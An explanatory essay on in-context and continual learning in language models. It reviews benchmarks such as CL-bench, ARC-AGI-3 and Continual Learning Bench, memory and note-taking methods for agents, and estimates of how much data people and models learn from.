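with probability 1 − δ, where |O|, |S| and |A| are the numbers of possible observations, states and actions and T is the number of steps in the context. Four times as much context halves this bound.

According to this analysis, training on many simple environments favours learning, but very long training can push a network back towards recognition because its stored knowledge of the training environments becomes very accurate. Wang and colleagues report that experiments with mazes and with a simulated cart that balances a pole agreed with the theory.

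The theorem also suggests how many steps learning without prior knowledge might take. It applies only when T exceeds 4|S|²|A|² · ln(4|S||A|/δ), which is about 6.8 million steps for a grid of 81 squares, five actions and δ = 0.05. This is a worst-case guarantee for a learner that assumes nothing, not even that moving left works the same way in every square. On a grid of this size, the transformers of Laskin and colleagues needed no more than 200 moves in their context, because training had given them suitable assumptions. People also bring assumptions to a new problem, so a model should be judged by how much it can learn with its prior knowledge, not by whether it uses any.

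### Learning a language from one book

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, seemed a good test because it is almost absent from the web. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues gave models a linguist's grammar, a word list and some translated sentences. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of letters it shared with a reference translation. The best model, Claude 2, scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. Google later reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the full materials in its context, translated into Kalamang about as well as the person had.

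In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that seemed to have learned a language from a grammar book had learned it from the book's explanations. They separated the explanations from the example sentences and found that almost all the improvement in translation came from the examples. Fine-tuning an ordinary translation model gave comparable translations, which suggests that the task needed little understanding of grammar.

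A translator can get much of a text right by matching words and phrases to similar ones in the examples. The models used vocabulary they had never seen before, so they learned something from the context, but the test gave little evidence that they could learn to apply a rule by reading an explanation of it. The models in both studies are now at least two years old, and the result may not hold for newer ones. It is still a useful warning that a model can do well with a textbook in its context without using the explanations.

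### CL-bench (context learning)

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published CL-bench (context learning) in February. It covers a much wider range of material, with 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks. To make the contexts new, domain experts invented material, such as the laws and court precedents of a fictional country or a programming language with its own syntax. They also altered real material, for example by changing a scientific definition, and used specialist or very recent documents that pretraining was unlikely to have covered well. Each context and its tasks took experts about 20 hours on average. A model given the tasks without the contexts solved less than 1 per cent of them.

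The inputs average 10,400 tokens, and the longest has 65,000, so they easily fit in current context windows. About half of the tasks come in sequences, where later tasks depend on the answers to earlier ones. The sequence itself may make these tasks harder. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (Li, Ding and Hu, 2026) proved for a simplified form of attention that earlier tasks in a prompt can bias the answers to later ones.

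Experts wrote an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria for each task, and an answer counts as correct only if it meets all of them. GPT-5.1 graded the answers. Its verdicts agreed with those of Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen 3 Max more than 90 per cent of the time, and human annotators who checked 100 of its verdicts judged over 90 per cent of them accurate.

The ten models solved 17.2 per cent of the tasks on average. The table shows the percentage solved by each of five of the models, overall and by type of task.

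| Model | All tasks | Specialist knowledge | Rule systems | Procedures | Discovery from data and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 23.7 | 23.8 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 | 23.7 | 19.0 | 22.6 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 21.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8 | 15.5 | 17.7 | 16.4 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 14.2 | 8.0 |

These figures understate how much the models learned, because a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion. A model that met each criterion 92 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 16.6 criteria of an average task only about a quarter of the time. Real errors cluster, so GPT-5.1 probably met fewer than 92 per cent of the criteria, but it must have met far more than 23.7 per cent.

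About 35 per cent of GPT-5.1's failed answers broke a formatting instruction, a fault that has little to do with learning. More often, the model ignored something in the context (55 per cent) or misapplied it (62 per cent), and many answers had several faults. Higher-scoring models tended to ignore the context less, but all the models often misapplied it.

In one task, the context was a manual for programming delivery drones. A user wanted an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and told the model to bypass the safety checks with a command that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro noticed that the command was not in the manual and refused to use it. But the alternative it wrote left out the mandatory request for airspace and did not specify which drone to send or where. The answer met two of the four criteria. The manual contains no difficult concepts, and an engineer would probably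 call the answer careless.

Other results look more like a limit on learning. When the models had to discover a pattern in data or reason about a simulation, instead of applying a rule from the context, they solved only about 12 per cent of the tasks. Among the rule systems, every model solved more than 29 per cent of the tasks on laws and regulations, but most solved fewer than 15 per cent of those on new mathematical formalisms. A model can often look up the relevant clause in a regulation, as in a reference manual. In a formalism, one definition tends to depend on another, so these tasks are the closest in the benchmark to Byrnes's linear algebra textbook. Switching GPT-5.1 from low to high reasoning effort raised its overall score only slightly, from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent.

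Dou and colleagues say that the knowledge in their contexts is new but that the model supplies the reasoning itself, and they do not claim to test new ways of thinking. They also call context learning an ability that people naturally have, though their main results compare models only with one another. All ten models date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the frontier models of autumn 2026.

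### Learning the rules of a game by playing

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games that, unlike a textbook, come with no explanation or instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, designed it to measure intelligence in roughly the sense of his 2019 paper, as efficiency in acquiring new skills.

In the games described in the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few actions, such as pressing one of five keys or selecting a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or what counts as winning. Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far.

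The designers avoided words, numbers, cultural symbols and similarity to existing games. To test novelty, they checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too alike. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered it only if at least two of them completed it without having seen it before. The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and 55 fully private games. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

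For each level, the score is

S = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number that a roughly median human player took, counting only the players who completed the level. A model that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. The score for a level can rise slightly above 100 per cent, but the score for a game cannot. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the last one contributes a third of the score and the first only a fifteenth. Thinking is free. The measure therefore captures how much experience a model needs, regardless of how much computing power it spends on each move.

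When the benchmark was released in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50 per cent. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the neutral interface that the foundation uses to compare models, and 99.9 per cent on one that uses OpenAI's own way of managing context. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls these the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long.

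According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its earlier moves and brief notes on them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it repeatedly had to work out the game again. OpenAI found in July that when it kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games nearly tripled, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

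| Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | semi-private | official, at release | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | public | official | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | public | OpenAI's, with reasoning retained | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the official leaderboard. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these figures come from different harnesses, and that Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none". The 62.7 per cent is therefore the fair figure to compare with March's, and it is still a very large rise in six months.

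The higher figure is just as relevant to in-context learning, because Astra's weights did not change in either harness. Astra had to discover each game's rules and keep them in its context. At its highest reasoning setting in the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using actions more efficiently than AI even when models could finish the games. The baseline is also fairly demanding, since OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games.

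The Standard run cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 a game before bonuses. The result also covers only one model. When Astra came out, Willison noted that Anthropic's competing model, Claude Fable 5, had no published score.

Developers have reported scores close to 100 per cent on the public games with other systems. These scores are much weaker evidence, because the foundation released a program that gets 100 per cent on those games by replaying human moves.

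### Perception, memory and prior knowledge

Well before Astra, people disagreed about what ARC puzzles measure. The first two versions of ARC consist of coloured-grid puzzles like those that SEAL learned to solve. In 2025, one writer took models' failures on them as a sign that a prompt might only help a model recall an idea, not teach it a new one. A critic replied that models failed mostly on very large grids, which they have trouble perceiving, or on puzzles that people also find hard. He thought perception would be an even bigger problem in the third version, because it uses games, which produce a long series of frames.

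They also disagreed about how well people do on the puzzles. The leaderboard for the first version listed graduates in technical subjects at 98 per cent and the best model at 75.7 per cent, but the critic cited a study in which people averaged about 65 per cent on a public set. The first writer agreed that trouble with perception might be distorting the results, though he still expected progress on efficient learning to level off early. The critic agreed that the most capable people learned new things better than models, but he saw models improving steadily and no sharp line between remembering and learning.

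*ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception does not hold frontier models back. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game when it used a harness that researchers at Duke had built for a few other public games, so it could evidently play from the information it received. On a third game, it scored zero with or without the harness. But a human-designed harness may also help a model make sense of what it sees, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate perception.

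Banwait (2026) argues the opposite in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*. He gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in different forms. When it received the grid as 4,096 numbers, it used up its 200 to 300 actions without finishing. When it received a picture of the same grid, it finished in 12 to 24 actions, and when it could also write programs to search for a route, it needed only 6. A person needs about 10. The difference is large, but he ran each condition only once.

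Banwait also tried a harder level. The model failed with screenshots alone but finished in 6 actions once he told it what each object was and how the game worked. He concludes that the model could plan well all along and that faulty perception had misled it. But he had given it the rules that a player is supposed to discover. The result shows that the model could use the rules once it had them, but it is weak evidence about whether the model could see the screen.

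Another of his results supports this reading. He wrote a program that perfectly measured shapes, connections and symmetries in the grid on 23 games he had not used to develop it. But its guesses about what each object was for, based on a single frame, were right only 6 to 50 per cent of the time. A player has to act to find out what an object does, however accurately it perceives the grid.

OpenAI's July experiment is better evidence because it kept the frames in the same text form and changed only what the model could retain. A change in perception therefore cannot explain why the score nearly tripled. Much of the apparent inability to learn came from a harness that discarded what the model had already worked out.

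Prior knowledge is hard to rule out as an explanation when models solve new puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* suggests that developers may have trained their models, perhaps unintentionally, on so many puzzles like those in the first two versions of ARC that the models hardly needed to adapt to new ones. When Gemini 3 reasoned about one of these puzzles, it referred to colours by the numbers ARC uses for them, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering.

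Even very small models can do well on ARC's first version after such training. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million weights, trained only on ARC data, that solved about 76 per cent of the first version's public evaluation puzzles but only about 17 per cent on the second version. Vakde says in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every concept in the first version's evaluation puzzles also occurs in its training puzzles. If so, a high score on that version shows that a model can recombine a limited set of concepts.

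The third version makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Most of its games are secret and have little in common with the public ones. But a developer could still generate thousands of similar games and train on them, which the foundation lists as a way to inflate scores. ARC Prize's account of Astra does not establish whether OpenAI did this. A model trained this way would still have to find the rules of each secret game for itself, but it would already be good at looking for rules of that kind.

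### How far from training

Astra recorded what it learned in a compact shorthand that it invented for each of these games, with entries for where the objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. In one game, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" was part of a plan to change the lengths of two coloured mechanisms. Byrnes and a commenter had disagreed about whether a model could write down a new idea briefly enough to build on it later, and Astra evidently could do so for the rules of a game.

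However, these rules combine ideas that Astra already had. The games are designed to draw only on what the foundation calls core knowledge: objects, simple geometry, everyday physics and things that pursue goals. Nobody had told Astra how a particular mechanism worked, but it knew about lengths, positions and rotation. The strict selection account can't easily explain how Astra learned a game's rules, because they are unlikely to have been among the tasks in pretraining. A looser version, in which a model assembles new rules from stored parts and uses its observations to choose between them, is still consistent with the result.

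Linear algebra also has familiar parts. Multiplying two matrices, for example, takes only ordinary multiplication and addition. But a learner has to build many more new ideas on top of one another than in a game. People can solve most ARC-AGI-3 games in a few minutes, and the designers aimed for at most about 20 minutes, so the chain of ideas in any one game must be short, while a student needs weeks to learn linear algebra. CL-bench (context learning) contains longer and denser material, including the new formalisms, but its published scores are for older models, and it is hard to tell from them how often a model failed because it could not grasp an idea.

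At least one fixed-weight model can therefore discover unfamiliar rules, write them down and use them as efficiently as people do, provided the rules are close to what it already knows. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and notes that its games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike the real world. The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent came from developers training new models that were better at learning in context, not from models learning in context for longer. The ability to learn from context therefore improved through changes to the weights.

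## Whether agents improve with experience

Each ARC-AGI-3 game is a self-contained problem, but a job is a long series of related tasks, and people expect an employee to get better at them. A high score alone doesn't show that an agent improves this way, because the model may have been good at the task to begin with. In one poker test of 120 hands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 340 big blinds (the larger of the game's two forced bets) with the earlier hands in its context and about 317 without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 76 with them and about 44 without. Gemini therefore seems to have learned at least as much from experience, even though Sonnet played far better.

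### The gain measure

The poker test comes from Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, who measure ability and learning separately. They run each system on the same problems with its history and without it. If r₁ is the average reward with the history, r₀ the average reward without it and r_max the highest possible reward, then

normalised gain = (r₁ − r₀) / (r_max − r₀)

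The result is the fraction of the possible improvement that the system gained from experience. It is negative if the experience made the system worse.

In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of Amazon products and reviews, such as how many verified purchases there are in Electronics. The database is deliberately obscure. A column called "vrf" marks verified purchases, and prices are in cents for Electronics but in dollars for the other two categories. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries for each question. A correct answer after q queries scores 1 − q/15, and a wrong answer scores 0. After question 20, a migration changes the database. Among other things, it adds a column with updated Electronics prices but leaves the old column in place, so a query that used to work still returns a plausible number, but one based on outdated prices.

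Suppose that an agent without its history answers every question correctly but needs 9 queries for each, which gives it a reward of 0.4 per question. With its history, it needs 9 queries for each of the first five questions and then only 3, because it has learned the layout. After the migration, it again needs 9 queries for each of five questions and then 3. Its average reward is 0.7, so its gain is (0.7 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4), or 50 per cent. If it never detects the migration, it might keep using 3 queries but get half of the last 20 questions wrong. Its average reward would be 0.55 and its gain 25 per cent.

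No real learner could reach 100 per cent on this task, because it would have to answer every question without running a query. Even an agent that knew the layout from the start would normally need one query per question to count the purchases, which would make its gain in this example 89 per cent.

A high gain can also come from a poor starting point. In a task on patient survival, Sonnet with a notepad had the lowest reward of all 12 systems but the highest gain, because it had done even worse without the notepad's history. Asawa and colleagues therefore also report a normalised reward, which compares every system with GPT-5.4 working without a history.

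### Notes and retrieval

Asawa and colleagues tested several ways of carrying experience from one problem to the next. The simplest keeps the whole history in context, while the others keep less. With a notepad, the model updates notes as it works, and the harness shows them to it at the next step. Mem0, a retrieval system, extracts facts from each step and stores them. In these tests, it retrieved the ten facts it ranked most relevant to each new step. ACE maintains a playbook of lessons and revises it after each problem.

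Researchers have used written memory in this way for several years. *CLIN* (2023) describes an agent that improved over repeated attempts at simulated science tasks, such as growing a plant, without any change to its weights. Its memory of earlier tasks also raised its first-attempt score on new tasks by 13 points.

External notes have practical advantages over weights. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that developers can revise or delete a single note and enlarge the store without enlarging the model. Writing to the store can't cause catastrophic forgetting, but the paper describes a similar problem, functional forgetting, in which an old note falls so far down the search rankings that it never reaches the model's context.

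### Results on Continual Learning Bench

The benchmark has 301 problems in six domains. Besides querying the database, the agents fix bugs in two open-source Python projects, work out which parts of a radio band are in use, estimate survival from studies of a fictional disease, play poker against opponents with fixed strategies, and forecast a furniture retailer's sales. In every domain, the problems share a hidden structure that an agent can discover only by working on them. Two or three experts judged whether each task was realistic, whether knowledge from early problems would be useful later, and whether performance should measurably improve. Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times on each task, except OpenAI's Codex, which they mostly ran once because of the cost.

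| How the system keeps its history | Model | Normalised reward | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Full context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2% | 19.5% | $49.6 |
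| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14.3 |
| Full context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6% | 6.2% | $15.2 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. The notepad and ACE results support this, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as full context did, though its reward was lower. The margins of error are also wide, at ±9.1 points for GPT-5.4 with full context. A stronger model did not necessarily learn more, since Opus 4.7 gained less than the smaller Sonnet 4.6.

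The gains behind these averages vary widely between tasks. By the published totals, Claude Code with Sonnet gained 65 per cent on sales forecasting, 44 on the database and 35 on the radio band, but only 7 on poker and 6 on fixing bugs. On patient survival its gain was −13 per cent. The small gain on bugs fits Amodei's argument that a programming agent needs little experience with a codebase because it can read the code each time. But no system found the structure behind the survival data, although the experts judged it learnable.

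Agents sometimes did worse with their own notes than with no history. At poker, Sonnet won about 317 big blinds without any history and 340 with the full history in context, but only 115 with its own notepad.

No system in the study changed its weights, so the results can't show whether moving experience into the weights would work better, as Patel expects. In late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* still listed only the original 12 systems, with slightly revised figures. Mem0 was now ahead of full context on GPT-5.4, with a gain of 22.4 per cent compared with 18.9 per cent. The newest model listed was Opus 4.7, from April.

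### Wrong lessons

Asawa and colleagues often saw agents hold on to a false belief they had formed early, despite feedback that their answers were wrong. Agents also made the opposite mistake of giving the latest feedback more weight than everything they had seen before. In the sales task, one agent decided that its last forecast had been too high for New York and predicted flat sales of about 230 a year for a king-size bed frame. When that forecast scored slightly worse, it predicted that sales of the same frame would rise from 321 to 580 over the next five years, even though the growth rates behind the data were constant throughout.

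Another agent failed to use information already in its notes. It had to estimate survival for 36 groups of patients, but the current study lacked the variables that defined 28 of them. Earlier studies had included some of those variables. The agent decided that the definitions belonged to another study and gave all 28 groups the same estimate.

Huang and Ma (2026), in *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, measured how often stored lessons harm an agent's performance. They took the memories that four systems had built on three of the benchmark's tasks, removed one entry at a time, and compared the agent's later scores with and without it. Depending on the system and task, between 12 and 33 per cent of the entries made performance worse. Some of the harmful entries relied on information the agent would not have next time, some did not fit the later problems, and others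 were out of date.

Their own method, RIKA, immediately stores what an agent observes, such as which database column holds the order amounts. A generalisation, such as inferring from one task that pending orders never count towards revenue, has to wait until the supporting evidence outweighs the contrary evidence by three. RIKA eventually deletes claims that stay below this threshold.

This method beat full context with all four models that Huang and Ma tested. With GPT-5.4, the normalised reward rose from 18.3 to 23.2 per cent. When they accepted every claim immediately, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on the database task fell from 0.281 to 0.225, so the checking seems to matter. The result needs confirmation from someone other than the method's inventors, but it weakens the conclusion that keeping everything is best. The agents still did not learn fast, as RIKA's average gains were between 20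 and 24 per cent.

### Adapting and retaining

An agent has to take in new information quickly without losing what is still useful, and these aims can conflict. Asawa and colleagues measured the two separately by looking at how agents perform after a task changes, for example when the poker opponent switches strategy. On the first problem after a change, an agent has only its older experience, so any gain comes from what it has retained. Gains on the following problems also reflect how well it adapts. Full context and Claude Code adapted best. Sonnet with a notepad retained the most but adapted more slowly, while GPT-5.4 with full context showed almost no gain on the first problem after a change.

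In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) studied the same trade-off in coding, online research and language tasks. They argue that a benchmark can't just string tasks together, because the earlier tasks may contain nothing worth reusing. They designed controlled sequences in which later tasks reuse partial solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier ones. These sequences made it clearer which memory designs helped an agent adapt.

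When reuse was not guaranteed, or when Shu and colleagues tested the agents on tasks from outside the sequence, the gains were often small and memory sometimes made performance worse. In real jobs, nobody arranges the tasks so that each builds on the last, so an agent has to recognise for itself when an old lesson applies.

### Five agents doing machine-learning research

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on longer tasks. Each task gave an agent 30 minutes to build a machine-learning solution, such as a forecast of electricity demand, a classifier for tabular data or a formula that fits a set of measurements. The agent could submit any number of solutions but had to choose one as final. The researchers later scored every submission on hidden data, using a common scale of 0 to 100.

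The tasks came in nine sequences of three to five related problems. One copy of each agent kept its session and files throughout a sequence, while another started every task with a clean workspace. The table shows how much better the agents did when they kept their earlier work. The two lead columns compare the best solutions found so far, and the last column compares the solutions the agents chose as final.

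| Agent | Time to first valid solution, with and without past | Lead after a quarter of the time | Lead at the deadline | Difference in final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.5 and 18.7 min | +44.6 | +1.7 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.7 and 16.3 min | +26.7 | +6.9 | +7.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.4 and 9.2 min | +18.9 | −0.5 | +0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.7 and 11.1 min | +18.3 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
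| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.1 and 8.5 min | +11.4 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Average | 7.9 and 12.8 min | +24.0 | +1.2 | +1.3 |

Experience helped all five agents early on, but by the deadline only Sonnet had a clear advantage. Most of these figures come from a single pair of runs, so differences of a point or less mean little.

The early lead of 24.0 points overstates the difference in solution quality, because an agent scores zero until it submits something that works. If one agent submits a solution worth 75 points after 7 minutes and another submits an equally good one after 15, the first leads by 75 points a quarter of the way through the run, even though its solution is no better. When Qin and colleagues started the clock at each agent's first valid solution, Sonnet kept an average lead of 6.6 points over the rest of the run, but the other agents' leads shrank to between −1.1 and 1.5. After they also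 subtracted the quality of that first solution, no agent had any lead left. Experience helped the agents find a first solution sooner, and sometimes a better one, but it did not make them better at improving it afterwards.

A quick start is still useful when time is short. In one forecasting task, Sonnet noticed that the data had the same structure as in the previous task. It reused its code, refitted the models and dropped one that was performing poorly. Its first solution was better than the final solution of a copy that started from scratch. But as Qin and colleagues point out, Sonnet carried over a working program and a procedure for adapting it, rather than a deeper understanding of how the two datasets were related. This kind of success is not evidence against Byrnes, who doubts that a model with fixed weights can build up new concepts.

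Agents could also learn the wrong habit from experience. In one task, Opus 5 began with a long series of tests and reached the deadline with nothing to submit. It then wrote itself a rule to produce a valid solution within about three minutes before trying anything else. In a later task it followed the rule, trained a simple model on part of the data, made two valid submissions and scored 0.978. The copy without this memory made eight and scored 0.998. Other programs were using the same machine's computing power at the time, which may explain some of the difference.

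The agents that scored highest without earlier experience also gained less from having it. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 80 points without it, while Sonnet averaged 70.3 without it and 77.9 with it. Perhaps the stronger models had already learned in training what Sonnet had to learn from experience. That would support Amodei's view that broad training can replace much of the experience people need, at least in machine learning, which the training data covers well.

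### The memory ablation

An agent that keeps its session has its old code, its old results and a record of everything it tried, so it is hard to tell which of these helps. Qin and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. They gave four of the agents a new session for every task in the energy-forecasting sequence and let them carry over only "insight cards" that the agents wrote. Each card recorded a claim, the evidence for it, how confident the agent was, what to do about it and when it might fail.

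Some sessions got cards from earlier tasks in the same sequence, some got cards from an unrelated sequence, and some got none. If the specific lessons matter, cards from the same sequence should help more than unrelated ones.

In the final results, related cards helped Sonnet and GPT-5.4 about as much as unrelated cards did. Compared with having no cards, related cards raised Sonnet's score by 14.7 points and unrelated cards raised it by 14.9. For GPT-5.4, the increases were 5.0 and 4.8. Related cards made little difference to Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The unrelated cards that Qin and colleagues describe were also about forecasting, so they may have contained general advice useful for any series. The comparison covers only four tasks for each agent, so it can't rule out a modest benefit from specific lessons.

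With related cards, Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol produced better first solutions than with unrelated cards, but on average they took longer to find strong ones. Sonnet's first solutions were slightly worse with related cards, but it found strong ones sooner. On one task, cards that closely matched the data led Sonnet to a valid model in 9 minutes instead of 21. It then stuck with the type of model the cards recommended and finished with a larger error than with the unrelated cards.

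### Hours of work and no human baseline

The longest sequence in Continual AutoResearch takes two and a half hours, so the results provide little evidence about improvement over the six months that Patel's editors need. On the sequences with artificial data, four of the five agents benefited more from experience on later tasks than on the first, which suggests that the benefit can accumulate. In a small additional test, Qin and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the same weather-forecasting task after two, four or six others, running each version only once. Its first solution was 3.6, 5.5 and 5.3 points better, respectively, than without the earlier tasks, but its final solution was never better.

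Some newer tests cover longer periods, though mostly in simulation. *MetaClaw* (2026) puts an agent through 44 simulated workdays, but each day in its main part has only 10 to 15 questions. *SCLATE* (2026) lets agents run over days or weeks on a simulated clock and finds that models differ widely in how they use the same memory. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) uses nearly 24,000 real files and 19 simulated applications, and agents must pass each level to reach the next. It calls continual learning a key challenge for current harnesses.

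Outside help can also look like learning. *AhaBench* (2026) has agents ask questions to uncover a hidden story and then tests them on a new one. Some models, most clearly Qwen 3.6 Plus, did better with earlier solved puzzles in context, but every model lost much of its improvement from hints once the hints were removed.

None of these studies includes a comparable result for people, so nobody knows whether a gain of 25 per cent is far below what a person would achieve. Snorkel AI is working on a human baseline for some of the tasks in Continual Learning Bench. This baseline will be harder to obtain than the one for ARC-AGI-3, because measuring the gain also requires a score without experience. To get that score for an agent, researchers can erase its history after every question, but for people they would need a new person for each of the 40 questions about the database.

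## How much more data models need than people, and whether scale closes the gap

A human baseline is easier to get for training data, because we can estimate how many words a person takes in while growing up. That number is tiny compared with the number of words a frontier model trains on. Some conclude that human learning works differently from anything in today's models. Others think most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, and that larger models would close much of the rest.

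### Counting words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words over 18 years, for which he uses the round figure of 200 million tokens. He puts the training data of frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the person's total, and 200 trillion is a million times. The K2 Team's largest model was trained on 17 trillion tokens, or 85,000 times the person's total.

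Children learn to talk from much less data. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a page on Wellesley College's computer science website, gives an upper limit of 105 million words heard by the age of four, assuming a child hears 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day. The author thinks the true number is ten to a hundred times smaller.

Breadth also explains part of the ratio, because a model learns organic chemistry, the case law of several countries and dozens of languages, and nobody's 200 million tokens cover all of that. But Patel thinks models need too much data for single skills as well. Companies that supply training data advertise for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, and he says each such skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples and scoring criteria. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, while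 a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. This evidence shows what developers buy, which may be more than a model needs.

### Counting what the senses take in

Words are a small part of what reaches a child's brain. Patel estimates that all of a person's sensory input up to adulthood would come to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. If the total is 10 billion, the K2 Team's model was trained on 1,700 times as much data as a person receives, and if it is 500 billion, only 34 times as much.

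The result depends on how finely one divides up the sensory stream. Ten billion tokens over 105,000 hours is only 26 a second, but counting bits gives a very different result. Each eye sends its signals through about a million nerve fibres, and measurements on guinea pigs suggest that a fibre carries about 10 bits a second. The second eye might add 20 per cent, since both eyes see nearly the same scene. A child is awake for roughly 200 million seconds before the age of 12, and so by this count receives 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits. That is about four times as much data as a model receives from a corpus of 40 trillion tokens, which is 6.4 × 10¹⁴ bits at 16 bits per token. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, assumed eight times as many bits per fibre and concluded in 2024 that even a four-year-old had received over 50 times as much data as a language model.

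Patel replies that blind and deaf people lack much of this input but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. That seems doubtful for a child in a signing family, who may get about as much language as a hearing child. Blindness is a clearer case. Byrnes thinks vision makes up more than 99 per cent of the data going to the brain, though he says he hasn't checked the figure and that people dispute how to calculate it. If he is right, children blind from birth get less than a hundredth of the usual data, yet they don't need a hundred times as long to learn.

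So the volume of sensory data can't be what makes people learn quickly. The senses could still help by giving a child something to attach words to. A blind child handles objects, moves around and learns what her actions lead to, so she can connect the words she hears to her experience. A model trained only on text has to work out what a word means from the words around it. But frontier models now also train on images and video, and Byrnes points out that anyone who counts a child's visual data should count these too.

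### Evolution as pretraining

Amodei suggests that pretraining partly corresponds to evolution. If so, it is unfair to compare the data needs of a model that starts from random weights with those of a child whose brain was shaped by hundreds of millions of years of selection.

Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold anything like a pretrained model. It has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, so each letter takes 2 bits and the whole genome takes about 750 megabytes. (Patel's own figure of 3 gigabytes allows a byte per letter.) The K2 Team's largest model takes up about a thousand times as much space as the genome, which also has to describe the rest of the body, not only the brain. And as *AI Learning Efficiency* points out, whatever the genome stores about language can't be specific to English or Kalamang, because genes don't vary with the language people speak.

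Children don't inherit the contents of a pretraining corpus, but they might inherit something more compact. Patel suggests that evolution found good settings for the learning process and good loss functions, which are the quantities the brain learns to reduce. He credits Adam Marblestone, a guest on his podcast, with the view that the loss functions mattered more. For example, a drive to investigate surprises might take little information to specify and still change what a learner gets out of every hour. If such an inheritance explains the gap, people do have a more efficient method of learning, and it came from evolution.

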